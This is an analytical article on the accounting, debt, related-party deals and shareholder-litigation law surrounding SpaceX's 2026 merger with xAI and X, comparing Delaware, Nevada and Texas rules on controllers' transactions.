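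In an ordinary purchase, the buyer records the business at the price it paid, including any goodwill (the part of the price above the value of the identifiable assets). If the business later loses value, the buyer has to write down the goodwill, and investors see the loss.

SpaceX used common-control accounting for both the X merger and the xAI merger because Musk had a majority of the votes in all three companies throughout the years covered. Under this method, the buyer adds the other company's assets and debts to its own at the values already in that company's books, regardless of the price, and restates past years as if the companies had always been together. SpaceX recorded no new goodwill from either merger.

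US rules require this method, so SpaceX did not choose it to hide anything. The rules treat a price that one person sets for both sides as poor evidence of value, which is close to the minority shareholders' complaint. If that price went onto the balance sheet, controllers could inflate their companies' assets by selling them from one company to another.

On 31 March 2026, two months after the xAI merger, the merged company's assets had a total book value of $102 billion. Accounting for the merger as an ordinary purchase would have added most of the $250 billion price to that total, probably as goodwill. The AI business instead carries goodwill of $11.2 billion, most of which probably dates from Musk's purchase of Twitter.

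Investors who bought shares in June therefore had no audited valuation of what SpaceX had bought and no separate accounts for xAI or X. A company going public normally has to include audited accounts for any very large business it has just acquired, but SpaceX left them out, saying its restated figures already covered both companies. It did give investors three years of revenue, costs and capital spending for the AI business as a whole. But it does not break down interest costs by business, and goodwill is the only asset it does break down, so outsiders can't work out xAI's own net loss or balance sheet.

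Restating the accounts also removes the companies' past dealings with each other, including anything SpaceX paid X for advertising or xAI for Grok. The only remaining trace of SpaceX's $2 billion investment in xAI in July 2025 is a footnote on share counts, which implies that SpaceX held about 54.9 million of xAI's Series D preferred shares. If those shares cost $2 billion, SpaceX paid about $36 each. At the merger price of $75.46, they were worth $4.1 billion, about double the investment after seven months, but that price came from a deal that Musk controlled.

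### The restated results and the tax allowance

The table separates the AI business (xAI and X) from rockets and Starlink, using the restated figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, rockets and Starlink | $7,426 million | $11,395 million | $15,473 million |
| Revenue, AI business | $2,961 million | $2,620 million | $3,201 million |
| **Total revenue** | $10,387 million | $14,015 million | $18,674 million |
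| Operating result, rockets and Starlink | +$468 million | +$2,027 million | +$3,766 million |
| Operating result, AI business | −$3,973 million | −$1,561 million | −$6,355 million |
| **Total operating result** | −$3,505 million | +$466 million | −$2,589 million |

After the restatement, SpaceX's accounts showed losses in two years out of three instead of fast-growing operating profits. Interest, mostly on debt that came from X and xAI, added $1.9 billion to costs in 2025, and the net loss for the year was $4.937 billion.

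The net loss was $718 million larger than the loss before tax, although a company that loses money usually records a tax benefit, which makes its net loss smaller. The company can generally use its losses to reduce the tax on future profits, and it records the expected saving as a deferred tax asset. If it probably won't earn enough profit to use that saving, accounting rules require a valuation allowance, which cancels the asset.

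SpaceX has a full valuation allowance against its US deferred tax assets, except for certain state tax assets and some investment tax credits that it can transfer to other companies. As a result, its pre-tax loss of $4,270 million in the first quarter of 2026 did not produce the tax benefit of about $900 million that would normally follow at the 21% federal rate. SpaceX recorded a $6 million tax charge instead.

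The mergers are the likely cause, because the losses came from xAI and X, and repeated losses are the strongest evidence that a company will not be able to use its tax assets. The 2025 tax charge fits this explanation. SpaceX paid only $154 million of income tax in cash that year, so much of the charge may come from cancelling tax assets it had expected to use.

Despite the allowance, SpaceX can still use the losses, within the limits of tax law, if it makes enough profit. It would then reverse the allowance and record a gain. But SpaceX assigns almost no value in its accounts to the tax that xAI's losses might save it, a saving that TaxProf Blog had suggested might be a motive for the merger.

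### The debt that came with xAI and X

Excluding finance leases, the merged company owed $22 billion at the end of 2025, of which at most $55 million could have been SpaceX's own debt.

| Debt on 31 December 2025 | Amount owed | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| X's bank loans | $12,470 million | 9.5% on about half; benchmark rate plus 6.5 points on the rest |
| Old Twitter bonds | $27 million | 3.875% and 5% |
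| xAI's loans and bonds | $4,990 million | 12.5% on four-fifths; benchmark rate plus 7.25 points on the rest |
| xAI's equipment lease from Valor, booked as debt | $4,507 million | not stated |
| Other equipment loans | $55 million | not stated separately |
| **Total** | $22,049 million | |

Taking on this debt was not necessarily an extra cost, since the $250 billion price of xAI's shares should already have allowed for it.

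The merger put SpaceX in breach of one of its loan agreements. It brought more debt into SpaceX's subsidiaries than the banks behind its $1.5 billion credit line had agreed to, and SpaceX didn't get a waiver until 2 March, a month after the merger. SpaceX calls this a technical default. It hadn't borrowed anything on the credit line, so the banks had no money to demand back. Still, a board that had worked through the consequences of the merger would probably have asked for the waiver before the merger closed.

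SpaceX also took out a $20 billion bank loan that March, at 4.58% interest, and used it to pay off nearly all of X's and xAI's loans and bonds. The repayment cost $18.9 billion, including $1.16 billion in penalties for paying early. If the benchmark rate was about 3.7%, interest on the old debts had been about $1.8 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion on the same amount at the new rate. The saving would cover the penalties in a little over a year.

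This was a good deal for the merged company, but it depended on SpaceX's credit. X's lenders had held a claim on X's assets, which didn't include Starlink. The new lenders had a claim on SpaceX itself, which also promised not to sell Starlink outside the group while the loan lasted. SpaceX's minority shareholders were thus exposed to debts that dated from Musk's purchase of Twitter.

xAI's bondholders did especially well. The penalty on their $3 billion of bonds was $518 million, so they received about 117 cents on the dollar plus interest. The bonds had traded at 113.5 cents just after the merger.

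The bank loan was temporary, and SpaceX had to repay it with money from the listing or from certain new borrowing. XTB's *SpaceX shares drop 6% after earnings* (2026) reports that the company issued $25 billion of bonds in the second quarter, and these probably replaced the loan. The debt is not an immediate danger. SpaceX's third-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash on 30 September, about twice as much as at the end of 2025.

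### The equipment leases from Valor

SpaceX's largest continuing deals with an insider involve Antonio Gracias, not Musk. Gracias's investment firm, Valor, leases AI hardware to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements.

| Lease signed | Total payments |
|---|---|
| October 2025, amended in November | $6,986 million |
| January 2026, amended in February | $6,633 million |
| April 2026 | $6,587 million |
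| **Total** | $20,206 million |

In a sale and leaseback, the xAI subsidiary sells hardware to Valor for cash and then rents it back. The subsidiary keeps using the machines but pays for them over several years (five under the April lease). This suits a company that needs many chips at once and doesn't have the cash to buy them.

SpaceX books the October and January deals as "failed sale-leasebacks", meaning that they don't qualify as sales under accounting rules. To qualify, the buyer must take control of the asset, which it doesn't do if the seller rents the asset back for most of its useful life or repays most of its value. SpaceX therefore keeps the machines among its own assets and treats Valor's cash as a loan and the rent as interest and repayments. On this basis, it owed Valor $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026, about 30% of all its debt and finance leases.

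Valor collected about $885 million in payments in 2025 and another $857 million in the first two months of 2026, according to crypto.news' *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors spotlight*, which retells a Fortune article. SpaceX's amended S-1 puts the 2026 total at $1.917 billion by the end of April. The crypto.news article calls the payments a "substantial income stream" for Musk's ally, which is misleading because most of the money only repays what Valor spent on the hardware. For the January lease, SpaceX recorded a debt of $5.365 billion and will pay $6.633 billion. Valor should therefore receive about $1.27 billion more than it put in, and it has to pay its own lenders and investors out of that.

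Whether the terms are fair depends on when each lease was signed. SpaceX recorded $186 million of interest on the leases in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests an annual rate of around 9% or 10%. That was reasonable for xAI in October 2025, when its bonds paid 12.5%. By April 2026, xAI belonged to a company that could borrow from banks at less than 5%. The comparison is inexact because the bank loan was short-term and SpaceX has not disclosed the interest rate on the April lease. But an independent director would have wanted to know why SpaceX still needed Valor's money.

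Gracias also had a clearer conflict of interest over the leases than Musk had in the merger. Bloomberg Law's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) puts the economic stake in SpaceX he controls through various funds at 4%. If SpaceX overpaid Valor by $100 million, those funds would bear about $4 million of the loss, while Valor and its investors in the leases would gain $100 million. Musk would bear about $42 million, so unless he has money in the leases himself, he had good reason to bargain hard with Valor.

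xAI was a separate company when it signed the October lease, so the lease became a deal between SpaceX and one of its directors only with the merger. The April lease was such a deal from the start, and SpaceX signed it before its written policy on reviewing such deals took effect. SpaceX has not disclosed which directors, if any, reviewed the terms. Valor did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*.

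The guarantee is also less clear than press reports suggest. SpaceX describes the guarantor as SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries", and xAI is now one of those, so for some of the leases the guarantee may come only from another part of xAI. According to the crypto.news article, SpaceX itself would pay if the subsidiary could not. If xAI ran out of money, this difference would determine whether Valor could make a claim on SpaceX itself.

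### Lawsuits, job cuts and a pay award for Musk

The merger also brought smaller and less certain obligations. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for lawsuits at the end of 2025, and many of the cases it describes are against X or xAI. A jury found that Twitter had infringed a video-sharing patent, and the award with interest comes to $172 million. X's side has appealed. A Dutch foundation wants between €250 and €2,500 each for 11 million people whose data it says Twitter misused, or at least €2.75 billion in total. In February a court refused to let that case proceed as a class action. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued two xAI companies over the gas turbines that power xAI's second large data centre, alleging that they lack the permits the Clean Air Act requires. SpaceX says it will defend itself vigorously.

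X's job cuts, which began in 2022, were still costing money too. SpaceX owed $443 million for them at the end of 2025.

SpaceX also took over a share award that xAI had granted Musk in November 2025, which would pay out as xAI's valuation rose. He had already met the first target and received about 25 million SpaceX shares, worth $2.7 billion at the merger price. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including those shares, and gave him 302 million restricted shares in its place. To keep them all, he must raise SpaceX's market value in steps to $6.565 trillion and build data centres beyond Earth with a capacity that SpaceX gives as 100 terawatts of computing a year.

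The swap favoured the other shareholders financially, because Musk gave up shares he had earned for shares he may never get to keep. But the new shares have ten votes each, which he can cast in the meantime. Together, those votes are about 5% of the company's total.

### Dealings with Tesla and Musk's other companies

The S-1 lists the following deals with Tesla and with companies that Musk owns or is affiliated with.

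| | 2024 | 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's purchases from Tesla | $191 million | $506 million | $303 million |
| SpaceX's purchases from Tesla | $4 million | $147 million | $4 million |
| Tesla's purchases from xAI | – | $2 million | $1 million |
| Tesla's advertising on X | $0.5 million | $4 million | $0.1 million |
| Tesla's use of SpaceX's aircraft | $1 million | $2 million | $0 |
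| Security services from Musk's company | $3 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Aircraft maintenance by a Musk affiliate | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| SpaceX's use of Musk's own aircraft | $3 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| xAI's rent to Musk Industries | $0.5 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Rent and tunnels, The Boring Company | $0.1 million | $2 million | $0.3 million |

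Only the purchases from Tesla are large, and in 2025 they came to about 3% of the group's spending on equipment and buildings. According to the notes to the accounts, xAI's entire $506 million in purchases was for Megapacks. That is more than the $430 million in press reports, perhaps because the two companies recorded some deliveries in different years.

In 2025, SpaceX itself bought $131 million of Cybertrucks, Tesla's electric pickup, which must be well over a thousand trucks. It paid the manufacturer's suggested retail price. SpaceX states that its agreements with Tesla are no worse for it than those generally available to unrelated customers, and the list price meets that standard, but a company buying so many vehicles would normally expect a discount. SpaceX does not make the same statement about xAI's much larger purchases from Tesla.

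In 2025 Musk's trust also bought $1,421 million of common stock from current and former employees. The S-1 does not give the price or make clear which of the merged companies had issued the stock. SpaceX valued its shares at $42.40 for staff options that October, adjusted for the later split, and the merger price three months later was $105.32. If the trust bought SpaceX stock at close to $42.40, the sellers missed most of that rise, and Musk would have known far more than they did about what the company might do next.

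The list omits xAI's and X's older agreements unless they continued after the merger. It also gives no figure for Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla announced in March 2026 and that could become the largest joint project.

### The dispute over what SpaceX left out

On 6 May, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to check SpaceX's financial disclosures, its auditor's independence and its accounting for deals with Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026), dated 9 June, stressed that Musk had extensive control of SpaceX and had also founded and controlled xAI. She asked the SEC to delay the listing and wrote of "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according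 to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*. The shares began trading three days after the date of her letter.

SOC's letter of 16 June made a more specific complaint. Most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX mentioned neither in the S-1, although the filing listed important events since the end of 2025. SOC also complained that SpaceX had not discussed whether these events called for an impairment test. Bloomberg reported that the SEC declined to comment and SpaceX did not immediately respond.

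The accounting part of this complaint is fairly weak. A business fails a goodwill test only if it is worth less than its book value, and common-control accounting had kept xAI's book value low. SpaceX doesn't publish that figure, but it is very unlikely to exceed the $102 billion of assets in the whole company, so xAI could have lost more than half of its $250 billion merger value and still passed. The departures also wouldn't have reduced the value of any large asset in the accounts. Companies generally can't count their staff as assets, and the "acquired workforce" that SpaceX does list is valued at only $9 million.

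The complaint that SpaceX didn't disclose the departures is stronger. People buying SpaceX shares would have wanted to know that most of xAI's founders had left, whether or not it led to a write-down. SpaceX did warn in general terms that "changes in personnel" were among the continuing changes to its AI business. That is a poor substitute for telling investors who had left, even if many investors had already read about it in the news.

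SpaceX's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, when the founders left, show no write-down of goodwill or equipment. The AI business's goodwill fell slightly, apparently only because of exchange rates. Later results have made a write-down less likely. SpaceX's net loss narrowed to $541 million in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026), and Gerut reported an operating profit for the third quarter.

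SOC said it would look in the SEC's comments on the S-1 for questions about impairment testing. The SEC keeps such letters confidential until well after a listing, but *Post Mortem*, by Usvyatsky and McKenna, points out that the agency has now released its correspondence with SpaceX. SpaceX tests its goodwill every year on 1 October, so its next annual report should include the first regular test since the merger.

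## The law on a controller's deal in Delaware, Nevada and Texas

A shareholder who thinks SpaceX paid too much for xAI could sue Musk and the directors who agreed to the deal. The chances of winning depend on where the company is incorporated, because that state's law sets the duties of directors and controllers. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, and xAI was incorporated in Nevada. Delaware law did not govern the merger, but Delaware courts have decided most of the leading American cases on controllers, and lawyers usually compare other states' rules with Delaware's.

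### Entire fairness in Delaware

Courts normally leave business decisions alone. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted honestly, with enough information and for the company's benefit, so a shareholder who merely thinks the price was wrong will lose. When a controller has an interest in both sides of a deal, Delaware courts start from a stricter test called entire fairness, under which the controller has to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Courts examine who proposed the deal and when, how the parties negotiated, what the directors and shareholders knew, and who approved it. On price, they can consider anything that bears on value, such as assets, earnings, prospects and market prices.

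The leading case, *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), shows why the process matters. Two directors of UOP also worked for Signal, its majority owner. They used UOP's information to prepare a study, which found that buying the rest of UOP would be a good investment for Signal at up to $24 a share. Signal paid $21, and UOP's minority shareholders voted on the deal without knowing about the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not fair dealing.

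The choice of test often matters more than the evidence, because a judge can usually dismiss a case under the business judgment rule before the shareholders see any internal documents. Judges can seldom do so under entire fairness, so the case continues until the parties settle or go to trial.

A controller can get a more lenient test by giving the other shareholders some real bargaining power. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which Delaware passed in March 2025, made that test much easier to get. The table excludes deals in which a controller buys out the minority.

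| Safeguards used | Before SB 21 | Since SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Entire fairness; the controller must prove it | Unchanged |
| Special committee only | Entire fairness, but the shareholders must prove unfairness | Protected |
| Majority-of-the-minority vote only | Entire fairness, but the shareholders must prove unfairness | Protected |
| Both, from the start of the talks | Business judgment rule | Protected |

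The protection has conditions. The committee must have the power to negotiate and to refuse, and its members must act in good faith and without gross negligence. The shareholders must know the important facts and vote without coercion. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), a deal that meets the conditions is safe from damages and equitable relief, such as a court order undoing the merger. SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controller. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as a controller only with at least a third of the votes and real power over management.

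Delaware changed its law through SB 21 partly because of a 2024 ruling about the dating company Match Group. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) explains that the ruling had expanded entire fairness review of controllers' deals and worried companies. Musk also had some influence. He urged companies to leave Delaware after one of its judges cancelled his Tesla pay award in January 2024, and Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) credits him with SB 21 in its headline.

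Delaware's supreme court unanimously upheld SB 21 on 27 February 2026, less than four weeks after SpaceX bought xAI. The case, *Rutledge v. Clearway*, began when an investor in the power company Clearway Energy challenged a deal with its controlling shareholder. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court considered whether the law took away powers that Delaware's constitution gives to the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, and whether the legislature could cut off claims that shareholders already had when it passed the law. The court found no violation on either point. Clearway's lawyers had argued that SB 21 did not "extinguish fiduciary duty claims" but set the framework for judging them. The investor's case now goes back to the Court of Chancery.

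### The SolarCity case

Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity is the closest precedent, because Musk was on both sides and his opponents called it a rescue. He chaired both companies and owned about 20% of each. His cousins had founded SolarCity, which installed solar panels on homes and owed $1.5 billion, according to Mogin Law's *“Jane! Stop this Crazy Thing!” Artificial Intelligence Antitrust Questions Get Extraterrestrial*.

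Musk first proposed to Tesla's board that it buy SolarCity in February 2016. The board turned him down then and again in March, when Tesla was struggling to build enough cars, but agreed to make an offer in June. It hired the investment bank Evercore, which found that SolarCity was running short of cash, and Tesla then lowered its offer. The final price was $2.6 billion in Tesla shares. The board made the deal conditional on approval by Tesla's other shareholders, and about 85% of the votes cast were in favour.

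Some shareholders sued anyway. They said Musk dominated the board, prevented it from forming an independent committee and pushed Tesla into buying a company that was almost insolvent. The other directors settled in 2020 for $60 million, which their insurers paid. Musk refused to settle and went to trial in 2021, facing a claim that could have reached $13 billion.

The Court of Chancery ruled in Musk's favour in 2022. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights applied entire fairness without deciding whether Musk, with about a fifth of the shares, controlled Tesla. He sharply criticised the process because Musk had spoken to Tesla's bankers about the deal, pressed the board to move faster and generally been far more involved than someone with his conflict should have been. A special committee would have avoided most of this. But Slights also found that the board had bargained, that its advisers and the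 director Robyn Denholm, who later became Tesla's chair, had acted independently, and that the price was fair. The shareholders' expert had valued SolarCity at nothing, which was hard to believe when its shares were trading for more than $20 each.

On appeal, the shareholders argued that Slights had let a fair price excuse an unfair process. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2023 and upheld the judgment. Mogin Law's summary lists "arm's-length negotiations" among the court's reasons. That phrase overstates the two sides' independence, because the buyer and seller had the same chairman, although Tesla's board did say no twice.

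A controller who used a weak process can therefore still win if there is good evidence that the price was fair, but he has to produce that evidence at a trial. Having no financial motive to overpay will not necessarily spare him a trial. Musk owned about the same percentage of Tesla and SolarCity, so an overpayment would have left him roughly where he started, but he still spent seven years in litigation.

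The xAI merger had fewer of the features that helped him win.

| | Tesla and SolarCity, 2016 | SpaceX and xAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's stakes (buyer and seller) | About 20% and 20% | About 42% and 49% |
| Special committee | None | None on record |
| Bank advising the buyer on price | Evercore | None disclosed |
| Vote of the other shareholders | About 85% in favour | None on record |
| Market price for the seller | Yes | No, only private funding rounds |
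| Public evidence of bargaining | Two refusals and a lower offer | None |

*SpaceX & xAI*, a post on the corporate governance blog The Race to the Bottom, reports a prediction that the directors would learn from SolarCity and adopt a stricter policy on conflicts. SpaceX had no written policy on related-party transactions until its listing.

Under SB 21, Delaware law would treat the two deals more differently than before. Musk's stake in Tesla was well below the new one-third threshold, and the shareholder vote might have ended the SolarCity case early if Tesla had disclosed all the important facts. The xAI merger would still be subject to entire fairness review under Delaware law, since Musk had a majority of the votes and neither safeguard appears in the record.

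### Nevada, for xAI's shareholders

xAI's parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., was a Nevada corporation, according to the merger agreement that SpaceX published. Musk had also set up X.AI Corp. and X Corp., which ran xAI and X, in Nevada in 2023.

The D&O Diary suggests that sending the merger's approvals through Nevada companies could reduce Musk's legal risk. This is true for claims by xAI's shareholders, but Nevada law already applied to them. Forming two Nevada subsidiaries for the deal did not take any rights from SpaceX's shareholders, because Texas law governed their directors' duties.

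Nevada has its own business judgment presumption. To make a director or officer pay damages, a shareholder must overcome the presumption and then prove a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Proving only that the price was unfair or that the director or officer was careless is not enough.

The duties of a Nevada controller who acts only as a shareholder were less clear until Assembly Bill 239 defined them narrowly in 2025. A controller must not use undue influence to make a director or officer breach their duty if the breach gives the controller a material benefit that the other shareholders don't share proportionally. If a committee of disinterested directors approves the deal, the courts presume that the controller did nothing wrong.

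These rules fit xAI awkwardly because Musk was its only director, so there was no one else on the board for him to influence or to form a committee. A shareholder would probably have to sue him as a director and prove that he knew he was doing wrong. The facts offer little support for such a claim, because xAI's shareholders could complain only that their company sold too cheaply, and Musk, who owned a larger percentage of xAI than of the buyer, would also have lost money from that.

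Their more practical protection was the right to refuse the SpaceX shares and demand fair value in cash. The Nevada procedure works as follows:

1. The company sends a notice within ten days of the merger, with a deadline for demanding payment that must be 30 to 60 days away.
2. The shareholder demands payment, and the company pays what it thinks the shares were worth.
3. A shareholder who thinks this is too low has 30 days to answer with a higher figure.
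4. If they can't agree, the company must ask a court to set the value or pay the higher figure.

The court values the shares as they stood just before the merger and cannot reduce the value because the holding is small or hard to sell. This is an advantage over a lawsuit, because the shareholder doesn't have to prove that anyone misbehaved.

However, even on the slowest schedule, dissenters had to decide by 13 April 2026, more than a month before SpaceX published the merger agreement and its combined accounts on 20 May. They also had little to gain, because Series E investors had just paid about the merger price and a court would probably have started near that figure. Anyone who took the cash missed the 28% rise to SpaceX's listing price. There is no public report of a shareholder using the right.

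### Texas, for SpaceX's shareholders

SpaceX had been a Delaware company since 2002. It moved to Texas on 14 February 2024, two weeks after the ruling on Musk's Tesla pay (SpaceX, *Certificate of Conversion*, 2024). If it had stayed in Delaware, Musk would probably have had to defend the xAI merger under the entire fairness standard.

Texas law did not look so different at the time. Its courts had long had a business judgment rule of their own, but a director with a personal interest in a deal generally had to show that it was fair to the company. Section 21.418 of the Texas Business Organizations Code gave such a director three ways to avoid a claim based on the conflict:

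- The disinterested directors approve the deal, knowing the important facts.
- The shareholders approve it, knowing the important facts.
- The deal is fair to the company.

Under either of the first two, those approving must also act in good faith and with ordinary care. One of the three is enough.

In May 2025 Texas went much further. SB 29, or to give the official name, the Texas Legislature's *Relating to the Formation, Governance, and Internal Management of Domestic Entities*, passed the state senate by 30 votes to 1 and the house by 109 to 7. It added section 21.419, under which courts must presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests, and in obedience to the law and the company's own rules. A shareholder who sues a director or officer has to do three things:

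- overcome at least one of these presumptions;
- prove that the director or officer breached a duty;
- prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an ultra vires act, meaning something the company has no legal power to do.

The shareholder also has to describe the fraud or other misconduct in detail when filing the suit. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Texas Mean Business* (2025) calls section 21.419 perhaps the most important change in SB 29. Texas courts already had the rule, but it mainly protected directors without a conflict, and SB 29 extends similar protection to directors with one.

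A new paragraph, 21.418(f), makes the extension. As National Law Review explained before the bill passed, the paragraph applies the section 21.419 standard to claims over deals in which a director or officer has an interest. The standard applies whether or not the deal meets any of the three older conditions. A director can therefore agree to a deal with his own company at an unfair price, without approval from disinterested colleagues, and owe nothing unless a shareholder can prove something like fraud.

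SB 29 lets a company ask a court to confirm in advance that the members of a special committee are independent. The company must notify its shareholders, who can take part in the case, and the court appoints a lawyer to represent everyone except the controller or insider. The court hears evidence, and its decision is final unless facts emerge that it didn't see. This could be a better check than anything in Delaware, where shareholders often challenge a committee's independence only after the deal. But 21.418(f) protects the directors even without the court's ruling, so a board has little legal reason to seek one.

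Musk's opponents would gain little by suing him as a controlling shareholder. Sections 21.418(f) and 21.419 protect directors and officers and do not mention controlling shareholders, but Texas courts have generally not recognised a broad duty of controllers to the minority. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), the state's supreme court refused to let minority shareholders sue for "oppression" under judge-made law. A suit over the xAI merger would therefore have to rest mainly on what Musk did as SpaceX's director and chief executive, and the new protections apply to those roles if SpaceX was covered.

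### Whether SB 29 covered SpaceX in February 2026

The new protections apply only to a company that has voting shares listed on a national stock exchange or has opted in through a statement in its governing documents. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026, more than four months after it bought xAI, so it was covered at the time of the purchase only if it had already opted in.

The public documents don't settle whether SpaceX had opted in. The certificate of formation it filed on moving to Texas cannot have originally included the choice, because section 21.419 did not exist until 14 May 2025, according to the Texas Business Organizations Code's *Presumptions for Directors and Officers of Certain Corporations* (2025). The bylaws SpaceX adopted for its listing do opt in, but its *Form of Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026) was still an undated draft when the company filed the S-1. SpaceX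 could also have opted in by amending its older documents between May 2025 and January 2026. A listed company doesn't need to opt in, so the statement in the new bylaws may be left over from an earlier version, or it may just be careful drafting.

If SpaceX had not opted in, Musk could still argue that the protections cover the merger now. Section 21.419 applies to a company that "has" listed shares, and SpaceX has them today. The section also limits who "has a cause of action", which could refer to the moment when a shareholder sues. On this reading, SpaceX's status in February would not matter.

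The argument against him is probably stronger. The presumptions concern how directors behave when they make a decision, so it makes more sense to apply the rules in force at that time. The same law lets companies set a minimum shareholding for derivative suits and requires the shareholder to meet it "at the time the derivative proceeding is instituted". Section 21.419 contains no such phrase, which suggests that the legislature did not mean to tie the presumptions to the date of a lawsuit. If a later opt-in counted, a controller with a majority of the votes could complete an unfair deal and then change the bylaws to wipe out the claims against him.

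The Delaware ruling on SB 21 helps Musk somewhat, because it let a new law remove claims that shareholders already had. But in that case a legislature chose to remove those claims, and the same result is harder to justify when the person who benefits also controls the company that opts in. No Texas court appears to have decided the question.

### Applying the tests to the merger

Under the strictest version of Texas law, a suit by SpaceX's shareholders would almost certainly fail on the public evidence. A merger is within a company's powers. Nothing on record shows that Musk lied to the board or believed the price was unfair, and he had little to gain from an overpayment. A shareholder would need something like a message from Musk admitting that xAI was worth much less than the price.

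The older version gives shareholders a better chance, but Musk would still have good defences. SpaceX's board approved the merger unanimously, and at least Donald Harrison and Steve Jurvetson had no known stake in xAI. If they knew the important facts and took ordinary care, their approval would be enough. The shareholders also approved the merger, and the law doesn't clearly exclude Musk's own votes, though a court might doubt that a vote he decided alone was cast in good faith.

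The dispute would then probably be about whether the directors took ordinary care. The companies reportedly had no fairness opinion, and they completed a $250 billion purchase two days after signing. If the directors relied on Musk's numbers without checking them, a judge could find that they had not taken ordinary care, and Musk would have to show that the price was fair. If they had studied xAI's finances for weeks, the claim would fail. Under SB 29, a court would never consider the directors' care without evidence of something close to fraud.

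| Law | What shareholders would have to show | Likely result on the public facts |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware (if SpaceX had stayed) | That Musk controlled both sides; he would then have to prove fairness | A trial, with a reasonable chance that Musk wins |
| Nevada (xAI's shareholders) | Intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law | Early dismissal; cash for dissenters |
| Texas without SB 29 (SpaceX's shareholders) | That the approvals were defective; Musk could still prove fairness | Uncertain; depends on what the directors knew and did |
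| Texas with SB 29 (SpaceX's shareholders) | Fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an ultra vires act | Early dismissal |

Musk's chance of winning in Delaware would depend on the price. The last private valuations slightly favour him, but he set the terms, and some of the money behind those valuations came from his own companies. A judge in the xAI case would have to rely mostly on experts hired by each side, whereas Vice Chancellor Slights, in the SolarCity case, had a stock market price, a bank's analysis and a shareholder vote.

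### No known suit over the merger

No shareholder of SpaceX or xAI is publicly known to have sued over the merger by early December 2026. The Tesla shareholders' case concerns the founding of xAI, and SOC Investment Group took its complaint about SpaceX's disclosures to the securities regulator, not to a court. The lawyers who wrote the merger agreement planned for a possible suit by barring either company from treating a shareholder claim about the merger as harm serious enough to justify pulling out. Such clauses are common, and this one doesn't suggest that the companies expected to lose.

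The shareholders' silence is weak evidence that the deal was fair, because they had very little time to sue under the easier rules. They may also have stayed silent because they were content. Most were making money, and many owned shares in both companies.

An overpayment harms SpaceX itself, so its shareholders would normally have to bring a derivative suit. In Texas they must first send the board a written demand and usually wait 90 days. A shareholder who sent one on 20 May, when SpaceX published the merger agreement, could not have sued until 19 August. By then SpaceX was listed, and its bylaws allowed derivative suits only by holders of at least 3% of the shares, a stake worth more than $50 billion. The 3% limit depends on when a shareholder sues, so it applies to the merger even if the section 21.419 protections do not. A shareholder would have had to send a demand by early March, based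 on news reports, to avoid it. Even that would have failed if SpaceX had opted in to SB 29 early, because the 3% rule can also cover unlisted companies with 500 or more shareholders.

Texas generally allows four years to sue for breach of fiduciary duty, so an investor or group of investors owning at least 3% could still bring a case until early 2030.

### The case for the Texas and Nevada rules, and against them

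Supporters of these laws mostly want certainty. Holmes and Spedale write in the Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, that the Texas reforms reduce legal uncertainty so that directors and officers can concentrate on business strategy. A director in Delaware may not know for years whether a court will consider a deal fair, and Match Group showed that the test itself can change. In Texas or Nevada, a director who is honest and obeys the law can be fairly sure of never paying damages.

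The SolarCity case supports this argument. Tesla's shareholders got the $60 million settlement from the insurers of directors who had approved a price the court later found fair. Musk spent seven years defending a deal that had done Tesla no financial harm. If entire fairness leads to this result even when the price is fair, it will discourage some good deals, and the legal costs will fall partly on the shareholders it should protect.

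Nuisance suits are also a problem. A decade ago, shareholders sued over almost every large American merger. Many of these suits ended when the company added a few paragraphs to its disclosures and paid the shareholders' lawyers, while the shareholders received no money. Under SB 29, lawyers in a Texas derivative suit can no longer claim fees from the company for winning extra disclosures.

That rule removes the profit from weak suits without blocking strong ones, which makes section 21.419 harder to justify as a solution to the same problem. Section 21.419 also blocks a shareholder who can prove that the company overpaid by billions, if the directors sincerely believed in the price. Controllers often believe in their own companies. Musk may have been convinced that xAI was worth $250 billion, but if he was wrong, his sincerity would not have reduced the loss to SpaceX's minority shareholders.

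Shareholders will also struggle to find evidence that someone knowingly did wrong. That evidence is most likely to be in private messages, and since SB 29, a shareholder's right to inspect a Texas company's records has excluded emails and texts, except those that carry out a corporate action. The shareholder can ask for more once a lawsuit is properly under way, but the complaint must already give the details of the misconduct.

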